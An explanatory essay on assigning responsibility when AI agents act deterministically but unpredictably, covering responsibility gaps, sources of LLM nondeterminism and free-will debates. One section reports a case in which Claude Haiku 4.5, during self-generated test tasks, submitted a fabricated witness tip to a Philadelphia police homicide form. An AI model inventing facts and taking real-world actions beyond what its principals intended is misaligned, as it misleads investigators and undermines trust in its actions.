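# Holding AI agents responsible when their behavior is deterministic yet unpredictable

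## The question and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions, often with software tools such as a web browser. Some agents drive cars; others write programs, fill in forms or place orders. When an agent does harm, two features of these systems make it hard to decide who is responsible. First, the agent's behavior follows from its code, its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) and its inputs, so in one sense it could not have acted differently. Second, the behavior often surprises everyone who built or used the agent, so in one sense they could not have prevented the harm.

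*Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, an essay in the National Catholic Reporter by philosophy professor David Danks and computing professor Mike Kirby, illustrates this difficulty with a short story. A self-driving taxi with no passengers parks itself in a lot to reduce congestion and air pollution. Someone hails it, and on the way to the pickup it strikes a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The taxi's code and sensor data determined what it did, but its makers could not have predicted its exact behavior. Danks and Kirby think many such systems are unpredictable in this way.

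They ask who deserves blame for the injury and who deserves praise for the considerate parking. They add that the surprises are part of the appeal, because people usually want AI to find an idea or a plan they had not thought of, and anyone who knows exactly what a system should do doesn't need AI. That is a bit strong for a taxi, since passengers don't want it to drive in surprising ways. A weaker version still applies, because a company uses a driving system that learns when nobody can list in advance every street scene it will meet.

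A real case from July 2026 did far less damage. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of those pages described a killing and asked for information. The model replied that it might have some, and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description. *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, quotes the company's account of the instructions, which forbade the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, enter personal details or make destructive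 submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The tip was stored in the site's records as spam, and no investigator received it. In October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of misbehavior, including submitting sensitive forms, and rates their real-world impact as minimal.

An agent's developer builds the model, its deployer offers or operates it as a service, and its user gives it a task. For the taxi, these might be a software firm, a taxi company and the person who hailed the ride. In Philadelphia, Anthropic had all three roles. But nobody at Anthropic asked for a message to the police, because the task left it to the model to come up with something to do on each page.

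### Two arguments, two excuses

The puzzle comes from putting two arguments side by side. One of them, the no-choice argument, excuses the machine:

1. The taxi's code, weights and inputs together fixed what it did at the crosswalk.
2. If they fixed what it did, the taxi could not have done anything else.
3. Nothing deserves blame for an act unless it could have done something else.
4. So the taxi does not deserve blame for hitting the pedestrian.

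The other, the no-foresight argument, excuses the people:

1. Nobody who built, operated or used the taxi could have predicted that it would hit the pedestrian.
2. Nobody deserves blame for an event that they could not have predicted.
3. So nobody who built, operated or used the taxi deserves blame for its hitting the pedestrian.

If the taxi and these people are the only candidates, the two conclusions together leave no one to blame. Danks and Kirby call this a responsibility gap, philosophers' term for a situation where it seems someone should be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions. They go on to look for help in medieval theology.

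Both arguments are logically valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. A person who thinks that the taxi or its developer deserves blame must therefore reject a specific premise. Pointing out that the pedestrian is badly hurt, or that it would be intolerable for nobody to answer for it, does not challenge any premise. The opening premises also don't contradict each other, since one is about what happens inside the taxi and the other is about what certain people could have known.

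The general premises draw on excuses that people accept every day. If a saboteur cuts a driver's brakes, she cannot stop, and hardly anyone would blame her for failing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility* similarly describes one standard notion of free will as a kind of control that leaves the agent able to do otherwise. The entry also gives an example that illustrates the premise about foresight. If someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect, it is doubtful whether he is to blame, even though he caused it.

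Usually only one of the two excuses is available. A hammer has no choice about landing on a thumb, but the person swinging it can see where it is going. An employer may have had no idea that a clerk would forge a signature, but the clerk could have refrained. Danks and Kirby place AI systems in an "uncomfortable middle ground" between moral agents and mere tools, and it is uncomfortable because the two arguments supply both excuses at once. Under them, the taxi is excused because, like the hammer, it had no choice, and the company is excused because, like the employer, it did not foresee what would happen.

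The Philadelphia case fits the pattern less neatly. In a thought experiment, the makers' inability to predict is given, but whether anyone could have predicted that a model with such a task would sooner or later invent a witness is a question of fact. Anthropic called what its model did "unintended", which does not establish what the no-foresight argument needs, since a company can fail to intend something it could have predicted. A smaller complication is that language models commonly draw random numbers as they pick their words, so the first premise of the no-choice argument holds for Claude only if those numbers count among its inputs.

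Both arguments apply equally to praise. By these arguments, the taxi earns no credit for keeping out of traffic, and neither do the engineers if the system discovered the parking behavior on its own. Philosophers nonetheless write far more about blame than about praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this partly to the common view that someone who deserves blame is open to sanction, meaning a penalty that others impose on an agent for what it did.

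### Four senses of "responsible"

Both conclusions are about deserving blame. "Responsible" can mean other things, and people often shift between meanings when they argue about AI in public. In "the company has a responsibility to test its cars", the word means a duty about what to do next. The four senses that matter here concern something that has already happened. With a drunk driver, all four usually apply to the same person, which may be why we use a single word for them, but in the taxi case they don't all apply to the same party.

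Causal responsibility means having made a difference to an outcome, whether or not anyone deserves blame for it. The person who hailed the taxi is causally responsible because if she had walked, the taxi would have stayed in its lot and the pedestrian would have crossed safely. But she did nothing wrong and has nothing to explain, and it would be strange to make her pay the hospital bill. The taxi is causally responsible too, which is consistent with the no-choice argument, but that alone does not establish whether it is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a young child, who can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility.

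Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act. As a first approximation, according to the encyclopedia, judging a person morally responsible involves crediting her with certain powers and capacities and seeing her behavior as the exercise of them. Philosophers have long disagreed about which ones are required. Holding her responsible means going further and responding to her in the way this judgment makes appropriate, for instance by blaming her.

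A person can deserve blame without having made any difference to the injury. Suppose a bystander sees the taxi heading for the pedestrian and has time to shout, but keeps quiet because she dislikes him. He is wearing headphones and would not have heard her, though she does not know that. She still deserves blame for her silence. She holds no position that obliges her to account for the crash, and where the law imposes no general duty to warn strangers, she will not owe damages either.

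Accountability, in the narrow sense, means owing other people an explanation. The taxi company's new head of safety, who joined a week after the crash, owes the pedestrian and the city an explanation of what the taxi's sensors registered, why it did not brake, and whether the rest of the fleet might do the same. He has this duty because of his job, even though he had no part in causing the crash, is not to blame for it, and will not pay for it out of his own pocket.

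Part of the dispute in Philadelphia was about accountability. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. That complaint would stand even if nobody were to blame for the tip, and even though the tip did almost no harm. The model submitted the tip on July 18. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says Anthropic came across it in its test logs on September 28, so for about ten weeks nobody knew there was anything to explain. Anthropic notified the police nine days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Even if a company cannot predict its agent's actions, it can discover them afterward, provided it keeps records and reads them.

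Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. If an insurer's policy covers the taxi and obliges it to pay for injuries, the insurer owes the money even though it did nothing wrong and cannot explain the software. It also made no difference to the crash, since the taxi would have hit the pedestrian under any other insurer's policy. Someone can also be to blame without being liable, as with the bystander. Lawmakers can assign liability to whoever is best able to pay or easiest to find, without first settling who deserves blame.

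Neither argument shows that the pedestrian will go without compensation or that the company may keep silent. A court's order to pay would not refute either argument, because it is not a finding that somebody deserved blame. Moving from one sense of responsibility to another takes further argument. Some people think that liability without fault is unjust, for example, and for them a gap in moral responsibility would also open a gap in liability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a concern with free will does not match many everyday questions about responsibility, such as those about mutual accountability. For example, the new head of safety owes the city his explanation whether or not people have free will.

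### Compatibilism and incompatibilism

The no-choice argument applies a much older argument about people to machines. A system is deterministic, roughly, if its present state and inputs allow only one next state. Philosophers have long asked whether praise and blame would still be justified if the whole world were deterministic, and their answers fall into two camps.

Compatibilism is the view that free will, moral responsibility or both can exist even if earlier causes determine every act. A compatibilist may say, for instance, that a woman acts freely when she does what she chose to do and nobody forces her, even though earlier causes determined her choice.

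Incompatibilism is the view that determinism rules out free will or moral responsibility. An incompatibilist may reason that if the distant past and the laws of nature fix everything a person does, and she controls neither, then what she does is not up to her.

Incompatibilism holds that people lack free will if their choices are determined, and many of its defenders believe that human choices are not determined. It is harder to argue that the taxi's choices are undetermined. Whether determinism is true of human beings is an open question in physics and philosophy, but engineers build computers so that the same program with the same inputs gives the same result. An incompatibilist can therefore consistently blame human drivers and excuse the taxi.

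A compatibilist about moral responsibility has to reject the no-choice argument, because it would excuse every person whose acts are determined, as well as the taxi. Rejecting it doesn't commit her to blaming the taxi. Danks and Kirby report that many modern philosophers think a rational agent can be responsible for completely predetermined acts, but that most of them also require certain abilities, such as the ability to shape one's own values, which a self-driving taxi almost certainly lacks. These philosophers would excuse the taxi for lacking those abilities, whether or not it is deterministic. The no-foresight argument depends on what the developer, the deployer and the user could have known, which compatibilists and incompatibilists can agree on even though they disagree about free will.

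## How an AI agent can be deterministic and still unpredictable

An agent's code, weights and inputs can determine what it does even though nobody can predict it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one run to the next, uses the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund request. The agent can look up the order, escalate the case to a human, ask for clarification or deny the request.

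### From the network to the act

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To get the next token, the network takes all the text it has so far (the customer's message, the company's instructions, the results of earlier steps), turns it into numbers, and combines those numbers with its weights by multiplying and adding. It ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal's toy version has only four tokens, one for each action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating 1.35, asking 1.0 and denying −1.0. A formula called softmax turns these scores, written z, into probabilities:

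pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + e^(z₄))

The result is about 64 percent for looking up the order, 20 percent for escalating, 14 percent for asking and 2 percent for denying. Nothing up to this point is random. Some training methods randomly switch off parts of the network, but this normally doesn't happen once a model is in use. The same text and weights then give the same probabilities, provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way.

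The software then has to pick a token. It can always take the most probable one, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can sample. To sample, it divides the line from 0 to 1 into four stretches, each as long as one of the probabilities, and draws a number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.40 falls in the stretch for looking up the order, 0.70 in the one for escalating, and 0.99 in the short one for denying.

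The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers with no obvious pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal use this to show that sampling is repeatable. If two copies of a model have the same weights, text and seed, they compute the same probabilities and make the same draw, so they pick the same token. Their texts still match after each copy adds that token, so they also pick the same next token and every one after it. So if the seed counts as an input, sampling gives no reason to reject the first premise of the no-choice argument.

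### Rounding and other people's requests

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the same prompt can still get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City".

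The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of the additions varied with the number of other requests the server was handling. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order. A different order changes the last digits of the scores, usually with no effect. But if two tokens are almost tied for first place, the change can reverse them, and the model then continues a different text. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the parallel parts of a chip finish their work at slightly different times. The lab ruled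 that out in this case by repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and getting the same digits every time.

Whether the system is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input. The server's operator can treat all incoming requests as the input, and the same requests arriving in the same way produce the same answers. A customer sees only her own request, but other customers' traffic, which she can neither observe nor control, can also affect the answer she gets.

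Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. The repeatable software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the makers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another system, LLM-42, which checks and if necessary redoes the computation only for requests that need to be repeatable, so the other requests take little extra computation. The paper concludes that exact repeatability is a tractable engineering problem, not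 a fundamental limit. If a company's agents can't repeat themselves exactly, then, it is mostly because the company chose to avoid the extra computation.

Rounding may also matter when a model samples. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the variation as a shift in the probabilities, which exists whether or not it changes the text in a particular run. In the refund example, such a shift would slightly move the borders between the four stretches of the line, so a draw very near a border could select a different action.

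### The world outside the model

A chatbot only produces text, but an agent's software also carries out instructions in the text, such as a command to look up order A173. The software adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The results depend on databases, webpages, clocks and people, all of which can change between two runs. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the random seed does not keep a webpage the same or stop a connection from timing out.

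The loop also makes small differences grow. In a conversation, a different token often changes only the wording. In the refund case, it can lead the agent to send the customer to a human instead of looking up the order, which changes everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent that searches a database for "active" customers in one run and for "active" or "pending" customers in another. The two commands differ by a few characters but retrieve different sets of people.

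None of this makes the agent itself random. The webpage in the Philadelphia case was selected by chance, but once it arrived, it was an input like any other. Together with the weights, the earlier text, the seed and the details of the arithmetic, it determined what the model wrote. The first premise of the no-choice argument requires only that these factors determine the output, not that the whole world is deterministic.

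### Unpredictable to whom?

A choice can be a mystery to the person who makes it and obvious to someone else. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) illustrates this in *A Turing test for free will* with the lunches he used to have with his wife at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known all along he would.

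Unpredictability in this sense depends on the predictor. An agent is unpredictable to a predictor that lacks the knowledge or computing power to tell beforehand what the agent will do. The same act may be unpredictable to a user who knows only what she typed, but predictable to a developer who has seen the agent do it a hundred times in testing.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson prefers a stricter notion. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he counts a system as predictable if any technology that the laws of physics allow could predict it without destroying it, even if nobody will build that technology for a thousand years. This suits his question, whether human beings are predictable in principle. It would be a harsh standard for a taxi company, because whether the company has an excuse depends on what it could have found out with the means available to it.

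A predictor can fail for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The most common is a lack of information. The taxi's developer has the weights but doesn't know who will step into which crosswalk next Tuesday. The developer also can't work through every possible input in advance, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of only 20 tokens. The passenger knows where she is standing but has no access to the weights or the seed.

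A second obstacle to prediction is sensitivity to small changes, which means that good but inexact information isn't enough. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured this sensitivity in two language models in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*. In one test, they adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt "The capital of France is" inside the model until two tokens were almost tied for the highest score. Then they changed those numbers in steps of one ten-billionth and recorded the top token at each step. The top token changed at about 16 percent of the steps, with no pattern that would let anyone predict the next result from the last.

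They had set up that near-tie on purpose. When they made tiny changes to ordinary prompts, most had no effect on the model's internal result, but a few made it jump suddenly. For long stretches, tiny changes are unlikely to alter an agent's next token, but then it reaches a point where two different continuations are nearly tied. The Feynman answers, for example, were identical for 102 tokens before they first split.

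Sensitivity to starting conditions matters less for predicting a digital agent than for predicting the weather. Meteorologists cannot measure the air exactly, and their small errors grow until the forecast is useless. An agent's state is stored as numbers in a computer's memory, which an engineer with access can copy exactly.

### No shortcut to the answer

Even a predictor that knows the agent's exact state and inputs has to work out what follows from them, which may take as long as letting the agent act. Lloyd's argument for this builds on the halting problem, which the mathematician Alan Turing studied in the 1930s. Suppose a program, the checker, could always predict correctly whether any given program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a second program that gives its own code to the checker, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker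 predicts it will run forever. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no program can correctly predict whether every program will stop.

Lloyd applies the same reasoning to decisions. He defines a "decider" as anything that takes in a problem and answers yes or no, whether it is a person, a dog or a phone's operating system. No general method can predict what every decider will decide, or whether it will decide at all.

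Real agents have deadlines, however, and an agent with a deadline can always be predicted by running a copy of it until time is up. Lloyd therefore adds a second result, which counts a failure to answer by the deadline as a no. If a general method could always work out the decision within the time allowed, a contrary decider could use the method on itself within that time and give the opposite answer. The method would then be wrong, contradicting the assumption that it always works. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider.

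This obstacle is weaker than it may seem. The theorem concerns methods that work for every possible decider, so a particular agent may still be easy to predict. For example, a customer can know what a vending machine will do when she presses the cola button without simulating the machine. Aaronson also objects that Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob has to predict what he will do. She should not tell Bob her prediction, because he could then defy it, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterward. Similarly, a company that had all of its agent's inputs could run a copy of the agent on a faster computer and know the result before the original reached it.

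*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) discusses an idea that fits AI agents better. Astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules, because Kepler's laws allow an enormous shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what it will do is to go through all the steps. Krumm and Müller conjecture that most computations are irreducible in an even stronger sense, in that any successful prediction, however slow, must contain a nearly exact image of the process. They propose several ways to make the conjecture precise but do not prove it.

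If they are right, predicting exactly what an agent will do generally means running it. That is little burden for a developer, whose business is running the agent. The bigger problem is usually missing information, because the developer cannot simulate a taxi's Tuesday ride on Monday without knowing what its cameras will see.

### Running the same agent again

After the ride, anyone who has the weights, the inputs and the seed, and who reproduces the arithmetic, can run the agent through the same seconds again and get the same action. An investigator can ask a human driver what she saw and why she didn't brake, but cannot return her brain to the moment before the crash.

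Aaronson considers this a deep difference, or at least a possible one. He argues that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of a person from a second copy of that person, since both would respond to every situation exactly as she would. Copying people would raise awkward problems, such as what to do with the original traveler on Earth if a machine could send her to Mars as information and build an identical body there. He thinks these problems might never arise, because chaos or the limits of quantum measurement may make it impossible to copy a mind perfectly. But people routinely make perfect copies of programs on standard digital computers.

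Engineers can also change something in the rerun. They could alter one input, for instance by giving the pedestrian a lighter coat in the camera images, and see whether the taxi brakes. Or they could keep the inputs and try 10,000 different seeds, to learn whether the act was a rare result or what the agent does nearly every time in that situation. People can only argue about whether a human driver would have stopped if the coat had been lighter, but an experiment can settle this for the taxi, as far as the simulated images match what the real cameras would have recorded.

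Reproducing an agent's act depends on good records. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that companies log the text an agent received, each action, each tool's result and each check along the way, as well as the final answer. If the company did not save a webpage that has since changed, the rerun starts from different inputs. If it did not control the effects of batching, the rerun may diverge from the original, as the Feynman answers did. Customers of a commercial service usually find it harder to reproduce an act than its operator does. Some services let customers set a seed but may promise repeatability only as far as possible, because the systems behind the service can change. A person harmed by an agent may therefore be unable to reconstruct an act that the company can repeat exactly.

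Being able to repeat an act afterward also doesn't mean that anyone could have foreseen it. Before the crash, the engineers could have run the taxi through millions of scenes, but they couldn't have known which one was coming.

### Predicting a kind of act

Such runs can show in advance how often something happens. Suppose an agent makes a slip, such as entering a false detail in a form, at 1 step in 1,000 on average, and that each step is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one step without a slip is 0.999, so the chance of getting through a 200-step task without one is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. If the company runs 10,000 such tasks, about 18 percent of them, or 1,800, will contain at least one slip.

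The company can be quite sure of that number. If it ran many sets of 10,000 tasks, 95 percent of the sets would have between about 1,740 and 1,890 tasks with a slip. But it cannot predict which ones. Its best guess for any single task is that nothing will go wrong, and that guess will be wrong about one time in six.

The agent in the example could be deterministic. The seed and inputs for task 4,172 may completely determine whether it contains a slip, in which case someone with the seeds and inputs for all 10,000 tasks could rerun them and list every one that went wrong. The 18 percent describes what a predictor without that information can expect.

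A person might fail to predict a single act, such as this taxi hitting this pedestrian or Claude Haiku 4.5 sending that message to the Philadelphia police on July 18. Or they might fail to predict a kind of act, such as a taxi failing to brake for someone in a crosswalk or a model inventing facts to fill in a form. People who say that an AI system is unpredictable often have evidence only about single acts. The no-foresight argument has the same weakness. Its first premise, that nobody could have predicted that the taxi would hit the pedestrian, is very plausible about that collision but much less plausible about collisions of that kind. The discussion of the developer's responsibility covers whether foreseeing the kind of act is enough to remove the excuse.

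People can also change how often a kind of act occurs without choosing any single act. Deployers can often adjust a setting called temperature, which divides all the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 raises the chance of a denial from about 0.1 percent to about 8 percent, or from around 10 denials to nearly 800 over 10,000 requests. The deployer would not know which customers would be refused, but it would be odd for her to say she had nothing to do with the refusals.

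Predictions about kinds also have limits. Failures may not be independent, because every copy of an agent has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. In the extreme case, a single change to a popular website has an 18 percent chance of making all 10,000 tasks fail, and nothing else goes wrong. The average is still 1,800 failures, but the company will see either none or 10,000. Tests can also miss rare acts. If a serious error never appears in 10,000 test runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 cases in ten million tasks. Finally, a forecast such as "the agent will do something wrong" is almost certain to come true, but it is too vague to help anyone decide what to guard against.

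### Would real randomness make a difference?

A company could replace the pseudo-random number generator with a device that measures quantum events. According to standard quantum mechanics, the results would be truly random. Aaronson considers the indeterminism of physics about as settled as evolution. Unless the device's readings counted as inputs, the code, weights and inputs would no longer determine what the agent did, and the first premise of the no-choice argument would be false.

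Very little else would change. The agent would still make mistakes in about 1,800 of 10,000 tasks, and its developer would be able to predict single acts about as well as before. If the company recorded the device's readings, its engineers could rerun the agent exactly by feeding those readings back in.

The new device does not seem to make the agent a better candidate for blame. Lloyd observes that when someone flips a coin because she can't make up her mind, the coin determines the decision instead of her. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that a random event fits the concept of free will no better than a lawful one. Yet anyone who excuses the original agent purely because it was deterministic has to withdraw that excuse once the company installs the device. Whether they should then give up the excuse or look for a better version of it depends on what sort of choice blame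 requires. If List (2025) is right in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a choice can be both free and easy to predict, unpredictability may have no bearing on that question.

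## Choice in a deterministic system

The no-choice argument starts from the claim that the taxi's code, weights and inputs fixed what it did, and concludes that the taxi could not have done anything else. Many philosophers accept the premise but reject the conclusion. Others accept both but deny that blame requires an alternative. List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60 percent described themselves as compatibilists.

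### The consequence argument

The best-known defense of the step is the consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen developed in a 1983 book. The argument is a precise version of the incompatibilist's reasoning that people do not control what follows from the distant past and the laws of nature, because they control neither.

*No Easy Compatibilism* (Cyr and Gilley, 2025) presents the formal version, which uses two rules. Under Rule Alpha, nobody has a choice about anything logically necessary, such as whether a triangle has three sides. Rule Beta extends the lack of choice to consequences. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether a storm hits the town, and nobody has a choice about whether a storm would flood it, then nobody has a choice about the flood.

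Let P be a complete description of the world in the distant past, L the laws of nature, and Q a true statement about something a person does today. The argument runs:

1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, then Q is true. (This follows from determinism.)
2. So, necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true. (This only rearranges step 1.)
3. So nobody has a choice about whether, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true. (Alpha)
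4. Nobody has a choice about P, because the past is fixed.
5. So nobody has a choice about whether, if L is true, Q is true. (Beta, from 3 and 4)
6. Nobody has a choice about L, because the laws are fixed.
7. So nobody has a choice about Q. (Beta, from 5 and 6)

A version of this argument for the taxi doesn't need the whole universe to be deterministic. The taxi had no choice about its code and weights, which its developer installed before the ride. Its inputs are a little harder to account for, because they depend partly on its earlier movements. Its cameras recorded the crosswalk only because it had turned into that street. But it had no choice about its first input when someone switched it on, and its first movement followed from that input and its weights. The second input followed from that movement and whatever was happening in the street, and so on up to the crosswalk, so the taxi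 had no choice at any point.

Van Inwagen himself later acknowledged a flaw in rule Beta, according to *The Consequence Argument*. The philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson illustrated it with a coin that nobody tosses. Nobody had a choice about whether the coin failed to land heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that nobody had a choice about whether the coin landed neither heads nor tails. This is false because anyone nearby could have tossed it.

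A stricter definition repairs the rule. *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* (Birch, 2020) in effect counts something as beyond an agent's choice only if it is true in every future open to that agent. The coin's failure to land heads no longer qualifies, because in one open future someone tosses it and gets heads. Beta is now valid, because if P and "if P then Q" are both true in every open future, so is Q. But whether the argument succeeds then depends on which futures count as open, and compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about that.

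Traditional compatibilists reject step 4 or step 6. Those who reject step 4, whom Cyr and Gilley call multiple-pasts compatibilists, would say that if the taxi had braked, something earlier would have been slightly different, perhaps one frame from its camera, but that the taxi was still able to brake. They don't mean that braking would have caused the earlier difference. Those who reject step 6, local-miracle compatibilists, say instead that the laws would have been slightly different. This works less well for the taxi, because if it had braked with the same past, its chip must have departed from the way such chips compute, which sounds more like a fault than an ability.

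Both replies conflict with most people's belief that the past and the laws of nature limit what they can do now. Some compatibilists therefore look for another reading of "could".

### If it had chosen to

An old suggestion is that "she could have braked" means "if she had chosen to brake, she would have succeeded". On this reading, the driver whose brakes a saboteur has cut could not have braked, because the car would not have stopped whatever she chose. The taxi could have braked, because its brakes worked and it would have stopped if its planning software had selected braking. Determinism doesn't affect whether such a conditional is true.

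List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, thinks this makes the ability to do otherwise too easy to have. Someone may have an obsession so deep that she can never even try to do anything else. It may still be true that she would succeed if she tried, yet nobody would say she could have done otherwise. A newer suggestion, that the ability is a general disposition, has a similar problem. A pianist may be disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly and still freeze at an audition, where she can do little to play better.

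List therefore keeps the demanding requirement that another course of action must have been unconditionally possible, and argues that a deterministic system can meet it.

### List's three conditions

According to List, anything with free will must meet three conditions, and anything that meets all three has it:

- *Intentional agency.* It can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how they are to be.
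- *Alternative possibilities.* It has different courses of action that it could take.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The last condition has two tests. List's intention to vote yes in a committee controls the raising of his arm if his arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. A particular pattern of firing neurons usually fails the first test, because a slightly different pattern would probably have raised the arm if that exact one had been absent. Someone who signs a contract in normal circumstances presumably meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker does not.

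List judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking what best explains its behavior. He takes this method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that anything whose behavior we can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is by definition an agent that has them. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the agency is real, much as the success of theories that include gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

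On this view, the second condition follows from the first. Economists explain a purchase by listing what the customer could have bought and showing why she preferred one item. Her preference can explain the purchase only if she could have bought something else. So List thinks that if we need this sort of explanation for an AI agent, we should accept that it has options too.

### One description, two exact states

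List argues that an agent can have options even though determinism seems to rule them out, because what counts as "possible" depends on how finely we describe the system. Suppose a parked taxi, when hailed, always drives to the charger if its battery is below 14.4 percent and to the passenger otherwise. Suppose also that, in everyday terms, we call any charge under 20 percent low.

| Exact charge | Everyday description | What the taxi does next |
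|---|---|---|
| 14.2 percent | Passenger waiting, battery low | Drives to the charger |
| 14.6 percent | Passenger waiting, battery low | Drives to the passenger |

The taxi is deterministic because each exact state has only one successor. But the description "passenger waiting, battery low" fits two exact states that lead to different acts. Someone who knows only that description cannot derive what the taxi will do next, even with an everyday description of the whole morning before it.

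List describes this using histories, which are complete paths of a system through time. A system is deterministic if any two possible histories that match up to some moment also match forever after. The two exact histories in the table don't violate this definition because the charge was different, so they never matched. The two everyday histories match until someone hails the taxi, and then they separate. The same system is therefore deterministic in the exact description and indeterministic in the everyday one. List's critics don't dispute this mathematical point, but they do dispute whether indeterminism in the everyday description amounts to being able to do otherwise.

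### Is the openness only ignorance?

Cyr and Gilley think the everyday description of a situation does not show that an agent has a genuine alternative, because it leaves out the exact state that determines the outcome. They imagine someone playing a video game who believes that she can bring about either of two outcomes. The screen looks the same for two different states of the code, each of which leads to only one outcome. If she learned which state the code was in, they argue, she would be right to conclude that she never had a genuine alternative. Likewise, a taxi with a charge of 14.6 percent would have gone to the passenger, but this taxi's charge was 14.2 percent.

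List replies that people always use "can" relative to certain facts, a point he borrows from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. A traveler can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus, in view of the available transport, but she can't take the plane in view of her bank balance. Kratzer imagines a judge who wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher tells the judge that the murderer could not have, given the whole situation, including all his dispositions. The philosopher has answered a different question from the judge's. List thinks the judge wants to know what the murderer could have done in view of his capacities as an agent.

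He also denies that a coarse description is inferior. Beliefs and desires don't appear in physics either, but few people conclude that they don't exist. In *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, he argues that van Inwagen's argument makes a category mistake by mixing statements about physics with statements about what agents can do. This charge seems too strong. Birch points out that a person can sensibly say she can try to stop a virus from spreading but can't stop it from mutating, although a mutation is a physical event.

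Birch then rebuilds the consequence argument to keep the two levels apart. He holds fixed the past, the laws, and the mapping from exact states to coarse descriptions. Nobody can change which everyday description fits a taxi in a given exact state. With all three fixed, the agent again has only one option. The argument also relies on the principle that an act is open to an agent only if it is physically possible at that moment. Birch admits that a compatibilist can escape the argument by rejecting this principle. But he objects that List's definition, on which only the coarse past limits what an agent can do, presupposes compatibilism and so cannot prove it. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches a similar conclusion with a probabilistic model.

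"Only ignorance" isn't quite the right diagnosis, though. Reading the battery meter removes the ignorance, but it is still true that the taxi could do either thing in view of its battery being low. Similarly, the traveler can still take a plane in view of the available transport, even after we learn that she is broke. But Cyr and Gilley are right that List has to let the exact past vary, which puts him with the multiple-pasts compatibilists, whose difficulties he had hoped to avoid. Whether this should bother him is a separate question. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, discusses the idea that free will never required "all-in" possibility, with every fact held fixed, and considers its potential underappreciated.

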